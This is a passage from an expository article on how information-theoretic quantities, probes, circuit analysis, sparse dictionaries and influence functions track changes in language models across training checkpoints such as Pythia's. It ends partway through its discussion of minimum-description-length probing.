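# Information-theoretic measures of how language models change during training

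## Checkpoints, stages and the basic quantities

A language model is a neural network that, given the start of a passage, computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. A training run sets these weights, starting from random values. At each step, the training software runs the network on a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. The developer stops after roughly a hundred thousand steps, or more than a million in some recent runs, and releases the model.

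Researchers who want to know how a network changes during training need copies of its weights from different points in training, called checkpoints. They usually compute some quantity at each checkpoint, plot it against the training step, and look for places where the curve bends or jumps. Many of these quantities come from information theory, the mathematics of encoding messages that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. Information theory is a natural choice because the number that training minimises is itself the length of an encoded message.

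### The loss in bits per token

If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 bits, and a probability close to 1 costs almost nothing. The training loss is the average over all $N$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Most software uses natural logarithms and reports results in nats. Dividing by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. A loss of 3 bits per token corresponds to about the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

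These bits literally measure the length of a compressed file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the link through arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into pieces, one per possible symbol, each as wide as the symbol's probability. In the paper's example, the first letter has probability 0.45, so the encoder keeps the piece from 0 to 0.45. The second letter has probability 0.6 given the first, which narrows the interval to 0.09–0.36. Its width, 0.27, is the product of the two probabilities. At the end the encoder sends a binary number inside the final interval. Narrower intervals need more digits, and these two letters need about $-\log_2 0.27 = 1.9$ bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the cuts and recover the text. *Language Modeling is Monotone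 Compression* (2026) puts the overhead from rounding at no more than 2 bits for a complete output, however long it is.

However, the receiver must already have the model to decode the text. Delétang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. When they counted the model's weights as part of the message, the compressed file was fourteen times larger than the original. The loss is therefore a codelength for the text given the model, and it excludes the bits needed to describe the model.

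### What the average hides

The loss is an average over all tokens, so an ability that affects few of them barely changes it. Suppose a skill affects one token in a thousand, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 8 bits to 1. The average falls by 0.007 bits, too little to notice on a loss curve. In the preprint *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use toy models to illustrate that structure learned on rare inputs contributes to a network's average performance only in proportion to how often those inputs occur.

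The total loss can fall smoothly even when many skills are each learned abruptly, if they are learned at different steps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such cases in a small network that learned to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped output digits by the shape of their individual loss curves. The groups matched the position of the digit (units, tens and so on), but none isolated the skill of carrying a 1, since at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. They then split each digit's change in loss into contributions from separate directions of movement in the weights, and grouped again. This time the purest group was 97% carries, and about a third of the groups showed a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already gone flat. Grouping on the plain loss had found no breakthroughs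 after that step.

The same method picked out grammatical constructions in a 40-million-parameter model that the team trained on English Wikipedia. In places, the curves for two kinds of phrase moved in opposite directions, so a gain on one partly offset a loss on the other. Both networks were small, and in the addition experiment the team measured the loss every 20 steps, far more often than public checkpoints allow, so it is still unclear whether the method scales.

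The evidence for larger models is cruder. In another preprint, *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks, and recorded when each model passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned the tasks in an order that a single loss curve does not show. Copying a word came first, followed by changes of case and word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder tasks and combinations of tasks.

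### Public checkpoint series

Much of the research uses Pythia, a suite of models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a collection of English text called the Pile, then trained all eight sizes again on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained weights at step 0, ten at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Models of all sizes received the text in the same order, and the team published tools to reconstruct that order, so a researcher can look up exactly which text a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

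Checkpoints are saved often early in training, when changes are fast, and less often afterwards. From step 1,000 on, consecutive checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a change that starts and finishes between two checkpoints appears only as a difference between them. Many studies use only some of the checkpoints to save computation. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of the 154, most of them 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens) apart.

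With only one run per size, it is also unclear whether a bump in a curve is typical of training or due to chance in that run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training nine more times at each of five small sizes (14 to 410 million parameters), changing only the random seeds that fix the starting weights and the composition of the batches. The runs developed in much the same way, except for two of the ten at 410 million parameters, whose loss spiked during training and whose final accuracy fell outside the normal range. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) added 1,314 checkpoints from short runs of three architectures, only one of which is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Among newer models, the main public source of checkpoints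 is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, which saves one at least every 1,000 steps and, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), has published 267 of them for one model.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs for the outcomes of a random variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its outcomes are easier to predict.

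KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected number of extra bits that someone pays for encoding data from a distribution $P$ with a code made for another distribution $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Take fair coin flips, $P = (0.5, 0.5)$, and a code that someone built for the biased coin, $Q = (0.9, 0.1)$. The divergence from the first to the second is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

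so each flip costs 1.74 bits where 1 would have done. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.53 bits. KL divergence is therefore no ordinary distance, and a study that reports one has to give the direction.

The expected training loss, called the cross-entropy, equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence from the true distribution of text to the model's. Nobody knows the entropy of English exactly, but it stays the same throughout training. If the loss on a fixed body of test text falls by 0.1 bits per token between two checkpoints, the divergence falls by the same amount, apart from sampling noise.

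Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains in $X$ once $Y$ is known. Suppose $X$ is a fair bit, say whether a noun is singular or plural, and some part of a network copies it correctly 90% of the time. Before looking at the copy an observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty; afterwards 0.47 bits remain. The copy carries 0.53 bits. An accuracy of 90% sounds nearly complete, yet in bits it is barely more than half. At 99% accuracy the copy would carry 0.92 bits, and at 50% none. (The 0.53 also matches the swapped divergence above, because mutual information is the average divergence from what the observer believes after looking to what they believed before.)

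### Present, extractable, used

The variable of interest inside a language model is usually a representation, the vector of activations that the model computes for a token or text at a given layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as part of speech, from those vectors. An attribution method traces an output to the inputs, internal components or training examples responsible for it. A probe and an attribution method can give different results for the same checkpoint and both be correct, because "the model has information about part of speech" can mean several things.

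Saying that a representation encodes a property can mean that the mutual information between the two is above zero. This condition is weak because random weights need not destroy the information in their input, so a network at step 0 can already carry a great deal of information about the words it receives. Van der Wal and colleagues note that an ordinary probe can learn to map even random representations to the right labels. The presence of information is therefore little evidence of when a model learned something.

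It can also mean that the information is easy to extract. Suppose a representation has two independent activations, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a property holds exactly when they differ. Together the activations determine the property, so the representation carries the full 1 bit. A logistic-regression probe, which can only convert a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, can do no better than predict 50% every time, so it extracts no information. A slightly larger probe extracts the whole bit. Ease of extraction therefore depends on the chosen family of predictors and how much data they get, and much of what changes during training is how easily information can be extracted.

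Finally, it can mean that the model uses the information to produce its output. Kendiukhov (2025) stresses in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that a successful probe shows only a correlation, because the activations may encode a property that no later computation depends on. Evidence of use comes from interventions, in which the researcher changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes. Behaviour alone is also not enough to show that a model lacks a capability, because a capability that it has but does not display can look the same from outside as one that it lacks, as Donoway and colleagues observe.

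### Stages of a measured quantity

A stage is a stretch of training in which a measured property behaves in one way, and a change point is the step at which an analyst judges that the level or trend of the measurements changes. Because both definitions depend on what is measured, a model does not have a single set of stage boundaries that applies to all its properties.

Even the scoring rule can change where a stage boundary appears. For example, a ten-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently and the probability of each correct token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the loss per token falls modestly, from 0.32 to 0.07 bits, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. Some researchers have concluded that sudden "emergent" abilities are artefacts of such metrics. Kendiukhov reports that others still found jumps after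 switching to continuous measures, so this explanation does not cover every case.

Liu and colleagues ran into a related problem, in that their result depended on the choice of threshold. When they dated a skill by the step at which accuracy passed a fixed level, the order of skills agreed well across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. The agreement dropped substantially when they used the same data but set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score. They suspect that a weak model reaches a fraction of its own low best score early on, without real competence. That is plausible, and it makes the fixed threshold the better choice for their purpose.

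Within one run, some quantities can also jump while others do not. In the preprint *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) described the representations at each layer by how far a document stands apart from other documents and how many directions its tokens spread over. In the deeper layers of eight finished models, these two numbers settle in one small region. They then followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of its deep-layer states inside that region jumped from almost none to the vast majority. In the same interval, the tendency of each layer to continue the previous layer's movement dropped to near zero. But the rate at which nearby paths through the layers converge turned positive without a jump.

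Set beside other results on the same training schedule, that early date is one of several:

| Measured quantity | Pythia models | Where the change falls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deep-layer states in the region typical of finished models | 1.4 billion parameters | between steps 256 and 512 | Song and colleagues |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks starts to rise | 14 to 410 million | around step 1,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |
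| Codelength of probes for linguistic properties levels off | 14 to 410 million | around step 10,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Task accuracy starts to track how often the relevant terms occur in the training data | 2.8 billion and larger | after step 65,000 | Biderman and colleagues |

Model size may account for some of the spread, but not for the gap between the two middle rows, which come from the same set of runs. These differences don't make the stages arbitrary, since a stage can be highly reproducible and still describe only one quantity. Michaelov and colleagues compared simple frequency counts with the probabilities that 1,418 checkpoints gave to words. They found that predictions first track how common a word is, then how often it follows the previous word, then the frequencies of progressively longer sequences. The pattern recurred across three architectures, two training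 datasets and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

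## What probing and attribution show across checkpoints

Probing and attribution are the two standard ways to study what a language model has learned at a given checkpoint. Researchers have applied both to entire training runs, so a newer measure has to reveal something these methods miss or give the same results with less compute.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model starts to represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The procedure is as follows:

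1. Collect sentences and label each one with the number of its subject.
2. Run one checkpoint on the sentences and store the activation vector at a chosen layer and position, such as the last word before the verb.
3. Split the sentences into a training set and a test set. Sentences that share a noun should go into the same set, or the probe can score well by remembering nouns.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the training set. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix $A$, adds a constant for each label, and converts the results into probabilities: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$.
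5. Record how often the most probable label is correct on the test set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at the next checkpoint with the same sentences, the same split and a new classifier.

Plotting a probe classifier's accuracy against training step gives a learning curve for the property it tests. Each checkpoint needs a newly trained probe because the model can keep a property but move it to a different direction in its activations. The plot should also include the accuracy at step 0, which shows how much a probe can extract before the model has learned anything.

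### Control tasks

A probe's high score can reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model older than current transformer models, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

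| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise.

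Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer because it makes words easier to identify. Part-of-speech accuracy could rise between two checkpoints for the same reason, with no change in how the model represents grammar. A study that follows a probe through training should therefore run the control task at every checkpoint, not just the last one.

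*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) criticises the control task for giving each word only one tag, when an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the control easier than real language and unlike it. Researchers still use the control task, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). An alternative is to score probes in bits, so that a probe that needs many labels to learn a task scores worse.

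Even high selectivity does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) traces this objection to two 2021 papers, one by Ravichander et al. and one by Elazar et al.

### Probes over a training run

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) conducted one of the first systematic studies of probes across pretraining. They trained their own copy of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. For properties such as part of speech, they trained linear classifiers. For other kinds of knowledge, they evaluated the model's own predictions, for example by checking whether it gave a higher score to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one.

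The linear probes made 97% of their total improvement in the first 20% of training. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best score. Many reasoning tests barely improved, and on one of them the untrained model did best. This order held when the team changed the size and subject matter of the training text. The result for reasoning is weak evidence about current models, which are vastly larger. These timings also depend on each test's own best score. Thresholds of this kind made the order of skills less stable in the 2026 preprint by Liu, Sun and colleagues.

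In a pilot experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried nonlinear probes. These scored much higher than linear ones even on the untrained network, so they could not show when the model had learned anything.

A recent successor compares probes with the model's own answers at the same checkpoints. In an October 2026 preprint, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested Pythia models on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where "are" should follow rather than "is". The model makes this choice with its readout, a matrix that has one row $w_v$ for each token in the vocabulary. It prefers "are" if

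$$h\cdot(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) > 0$$

where $h$ is the final activation vector. A probe is free to pick any direction, but the model can only use the difference between these two rows. If singular and plural subjects separate along some other direction, the probe succeeds and the model still guesses.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the probe was close to perfect by step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, while the model's own choices were at chance. Replacing the readout with one from any other intermediate checkpoint did not improve those choices. A probe that saw only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, presumably because the nouns in its test set were new to it. The activations must therefore have contained something more general than the identity of the nouns. Step 512 is far earlier than the 20% of training in *Probing Across Time*, but the two results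 are compatible because choosing between singular and plural in simple sentences is much easier than a whole suite of linguistic tasks.

He and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the readout, which is still being trained. They found that it changes most between steps 512 and about 1,600. The best evidence that it lags behind the activations comes from ordinary text. Applying the step-1,000 readout to the 1-billion-parameter model's activations from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (about 2.2 bits) per token. The evidence is weaker for subject–verb agreement. Applying the final readout to activations from step 1,000 raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when they rotated the final readout to align with the step-1,000 readout.

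They also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the model's predictions caught up with the probe sooner, and the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. They trained each model only once, and the readout makes up about 42% of the weights at that size, compared with roughly 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. It is therefore uncertain how much of the delay in larger models is due to the readout's learning speed. Still, when a model's answers improve within the first couple of thousand steps, the cause may be a better readout rather than new knowledge in the layers below.

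### Patching and induction heads

Attribution methods test directly whether a model uses the information it encodes. The basic technique for internal components is activation patching, which needs two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the second version, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John".

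As Kendiukhov describes the method, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on the altered sentence, but replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the answer switches, the component carries information that decides the answer. Patching from the altered sentence into the original tests whether the model needs the component to get the original right.

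The induction head is the best-known component that researchers have followed through training. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" has just appeared again, the induction head raises the probability of "B". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before. The induction head can then find the token that followed the earlier "A" and copy it.

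Olsson and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers. According to Kendiukhov, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, when its induction heads formed. Before the change, the models scored less than 0.15 nats on the team's measure of in-context learning (the use of earlier text to improve later predictions). Afterwards they scored about 0.4 nats, regardless of size. At Pythia's batch size, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would correspond to steps 1,200 to 2,400.

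### Circuits over training

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. To find one by exact patching, a researcher has to test the connections separately, which takes more runs the larger the model is. Tigges and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each connection from gradients. To a first approximation, the effect of changing an activation from $a$ to $a'$ on a score $m$ is

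$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

and a handful of passes through the model gives this estimate for all connections at once. They averaged the gradient over several points between the two inputs to make the estimate more reliable. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that retained at least 80% of the model's performance when they fed everything outside the set with activations from the altered sentence.

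They repeated this at checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks: the sentence about John and Mary, the gender of pronouns, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, around step 1,000, which agrees with the earlier work. The heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000), during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. Larger models did not develop these heads sooner.

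After that, individual heads kept changing roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model continued to solve the task. To test whether its method had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the circuit depended on the expected type of head. This dependence stayed fairly stable. A researcher who tracked only that head would have recorded a stage boundary at 30 billion tokens that did not exist for the circuit as a whole.

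The head scores of Tigges and colleagues are among the measurements that He and colleagues list as passing through the readout, and the first heads appear in the same stretch of training in which the readout changes most. This overlap does not show that the early dates for the heads are wrong, but it is unclear how much of each rise in the scores comes from the heads rather than the readout.

### Features in a shared dictionary

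One attention head or neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, so researchers use sparse dictionaries to break activations into smaller parts. A dictionary contains thousands of directions, called features, and an auxiliary network learns to rebuild each activation vector from just a few of them. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as plural nouns. However, when researchers fit separate dictionaries to two checkpoints, the features are numbered differently, so it is hard to tell which feature in one corresponds to which in the other.

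Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solved this by fitting one dictionary to 32 Pythia checkpoints at once, a design known as a crosscoder. If $a^t(x)$ is the activation vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, then

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^t\, a^t(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^t(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^t f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^t$$

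All checkpoints share the feature strengths $f(x)$, but each has its own matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^t$ for rebuilding its activations. Training penalises the use of many features, so a feature's vector in $W_{\text{dec}}^t$ shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help. The vector's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint $t$. To check this, the team trained linear probes to detect each feature, and the probes made fewer errors where the vectors were longer (average correlation of −0.87).

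Some features existed in the untrained network, weakened around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, so a probe trained at step 512 would probably work poorly at step 2,000. Features that respond to the preceding token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

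The last range is at least ten times later in training than the date for induction heads. I think the most likely explanation is that the two studies count different things. A few heads can implement the copying operation early, while features for particular kinds of repeated text accumulate for much longer. The studies also used different tests and models. For this comparison, Ge and colleagues looked at only one middle layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is larger than any model in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits.

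The choice of checkpoints can also affect the result. He and colleagues fitted a similar dictionary to the rows of the readout, and 24% of the features in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% of the features showed this pattern.

A feature's presence still does not prove that the model uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would suffer if they set a feature to zero. They call this the indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$, and compare its size across checkpoints:

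$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

The researchers chose checkpoints on either side of visible changes in performance. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, accuracy on agreement climbed from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (about steps 60 to 1,900), so they compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The relative importance of a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", was 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at these checkpoints. The feature barely mattered at the first checkpoint, even though the model could already handle some kinds of agreement. The relative importance of a feature for the noun "woman" fell from 0.55 to 0.10, then partly recovered to 0.34, a change that an accuracy curve would not show.

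The ratio can be misleading because a feature with a tiny effect at every checkpoint can still have a share near 1 at one of them. Taking absolute values also hides whether the feature helped or hurt. Bayazit and colleagues reduce the first problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) also used sparse dictionaries in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They reported that concepts from several subject areas appear at clear thresholds in both training time and model size.

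### Influence of training examples

Attribution can also trace a prediction back to the training text. Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ takes one small training step, with learning rate $\eta$, on an example $z$. The loss on some other text $q$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ improves the prediction of $q$. Evaluating this expression at each checkpoint shows which kinds of text help the model predict which others at that point in training.

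An influence function answers a slightly different question: how would the loss on $q$ change if $z$ had counted for slightly more in the training set and the model had trained to the end? The answer has to account for all the other examples, which pull the weights back. It does so through the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss:

$$I(z,q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

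A negative value means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the loss on $q$. The curvature correction can change whether $z$ appears to help or harm $q$. Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients of (1, 0.2) for $z$ and (1, −0.2) for $q$, and curvatures of 10 and 0.1 along the two parameters. The product of the gradients is 0.96, so a single step on $z$ helps $q$. The influence function gives $-(0.1 - 0.4) = +0.3$, so in the long run $z$ harms $q$. This happens because the rest of the data constrains the second parameter much less than the first, and the gradients of $z$ and $q$ have opposite signs along the second.

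Both the gradients and the curvature change during training, so the influence of one example on another can grow, shrink or change sign. Early on, when predictions mostly follow word frequency, training on almost any ordinary text should improve predictions on any other. Later, text with the same construction or subject matter should help more. A stagewise analysis computes influences between groups of examples at each checkpoint to find the steps at which the pattern changes, which can't be predicted from the formula alone.

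It also assumes that the weights have reached a minimum of the loss, which is false at nearly every intermediate checkpoint. At those checkpoints the loss can curve downwards in some directions, and the inverse of $H$ may then give meaningless values. Researchers usually deal with this by adding a constant to the diagonal of $H$, but they have to choose the constant, and their choice affects the result.

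### Inputs and costs

| Method | What the researcher has to supply | Work at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | labelled text, a layer, a control task | one pass over the text and a small classifier |
| Exact patching | pairs of inputs, a score for the answer | a separate run for every component or connection |
| Circuit from gradients | the same, plus a required level of performance | a fixed number of passes, then a search for the smallest circuit |
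| Shared sparse dictionary | a layer, a body of text, the number of features, the set of checkpoints | activations for hundreds of millions of tokens, plus an extra encoder and decoder |
| Influence function | a text to explain, candidate training examples, an approximation of the Hessian | one gradient for every candidate |

Probing takes little computation. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that all their probing used 345 kWh of electricity, compared with 4,104 kWh for the six training runs. Searching for circuits takes more computation than probing, and Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their search to save computation.

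The largest dictionary that Ge and colleagues fitted to the 160-million-parameter Pythia has 98,304 features, and the model's activation vectors have 768 numbers each. The encoder and decoder for one checkpoint therefore contain about 151 million weights, nearly as many as the model itself, and those for all 32 checkpoints contain about 4.8 billion. The team trained the dictionary on 800 million tokens. Bayazit and colleagues reduced the computation by using two or three checkpoints at a time and 400 million tokens, but they had to know in advance which checkpoints to compare.

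The main difficulty with influence functions is the number of candidate training examples. Scoring all the text a Pythia model saw between two neighbouring checkpoints takes about as much gradient computation as training on it did. The Hessian of a billion-parameter model would also have $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

Most of these methods also depend on knowing what to look for. A probe can show when a property emerges only if someone has labelled that property. Tigges and colleagues recognised name-copying and induction heads with tests from earlier work on finished models, so they would have missed any kind of head that exists only in the middle of training. A sparse dictionary learns its features without labels, but someone still has to work out what the features mean. Ge and colleagues used hand-written rules to identify a few familiar types and had the language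 model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 other features. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

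## Probes scored in bits

Accuracy is a coarse way to score a probe because it ignores how confident the probe was and how many labelled examples it needed. Replacing accuracy with the mutual information between a representation and a label would give a score in bits that does not depend on any particular probe, but that score alone cannot show that a model has learned anything about syntax.

### The data processing objection

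The problem comes from the data processing inequality, which holds that no computation on a variable can increase the information it carries about something else. If a network computes a representation $R$ from a text $S$, and $T$ is a label such as part of speech, then

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

A network computes its representation from the text, so the representation can't contain more information about a label, such as a word's syntactic role, than the text does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves that the representation contains exactly as much information as the text if the network never gives the same vector to two different words in context, because each vector then identifies the sentence it came from. This assumption is mild because activations are real numbers and, ignoring rounding, two vectors have practically no chance of matching exactly.

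This proof also applies to untrained networks, because random weights almost never map two sentences to the same vector. A plot of mutual information against training step would therefore be a horizontal line starting at step 0. Its height would depend on the language and the labels, not on the model.

Estimates of mutual information do differ between networks, but only because nobody can compute the true value. Researchers instead train a probe $q$ and measure its average loss on test data, $H_q(T \mid R)$, which gives a lower bound:

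$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The bound is lower than the true mutual information by the KL divergence from the true distribution of labels to the probe's predictions. A better probe tightens the bound, so researchers estimating mutual information should use the most powerful probe available, even if it has low selectivity.

The team behind the proof followed this advice, training 50 networks for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. An estimated 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained given the vectors of multilingual BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and 0.39 bits given fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. In Turkish, BERT left more uncertainty than fastText, 0.36 bits compared with 0.23. In theory it cannot leave more, because BERT's vector identifies the word and therefore contains everything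 the fastText vector does. The team attributed the result to the limited data for training the probes. Even these estimates thus depended on how easy the information was to extract, and the team called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

### Usable information

One candidate had appeared two months earlier, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020). Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to an opponent who lacks the computing power to decrypt it. The definition therefore starts from a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear probes:

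$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(T \mid R)\right]$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve when given the representation $R$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the lowest when given an empty input. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

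In the earlier example, logistic regression can extract no information about whether two independent binary activations differ, while a small nonlinear network can extract 1 bit. If the model computes whether they differ and stores the result as a new activation, the usable information for logistic regression rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the mutual information stays the same. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because the computation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

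Usable information can therefore rise during training. To estimate it at a checkpoint, a researcher trains a probe from the chosen family and subtracts its loss on test data from the loss of the best constant prediction. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the best constant prediction has a loss of 1 bit, so a test loss of 0.3 bits means 0.7 bits of usable information. The same subtraction works for single examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the result for a single example can be negative if the predictor would have done better to ignore the input.

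However, the definition assumes that the observer already has the best predictor in the family. Suppose a probe needs 20,000 labelled words to reach its lowest loss, 0.3 bits, at an early checkpoint, but only 200 to reach the same lowest loss at a later one. The usable information is the same at both checkpoints, although a researcher would surely call the later representation easier to read.

### Variational and online codes

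Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of finding the probe in its score. They imagine a sender who has the representations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. Without a probe, $n$ labels with $K$ possible values take $n\log_2 K$ bits. If both sides had the same trained probe, the labels would take as many bits as the probe's total loss, measured in bits. But the receiver does not have the probe, so the sender has to convey that as well.

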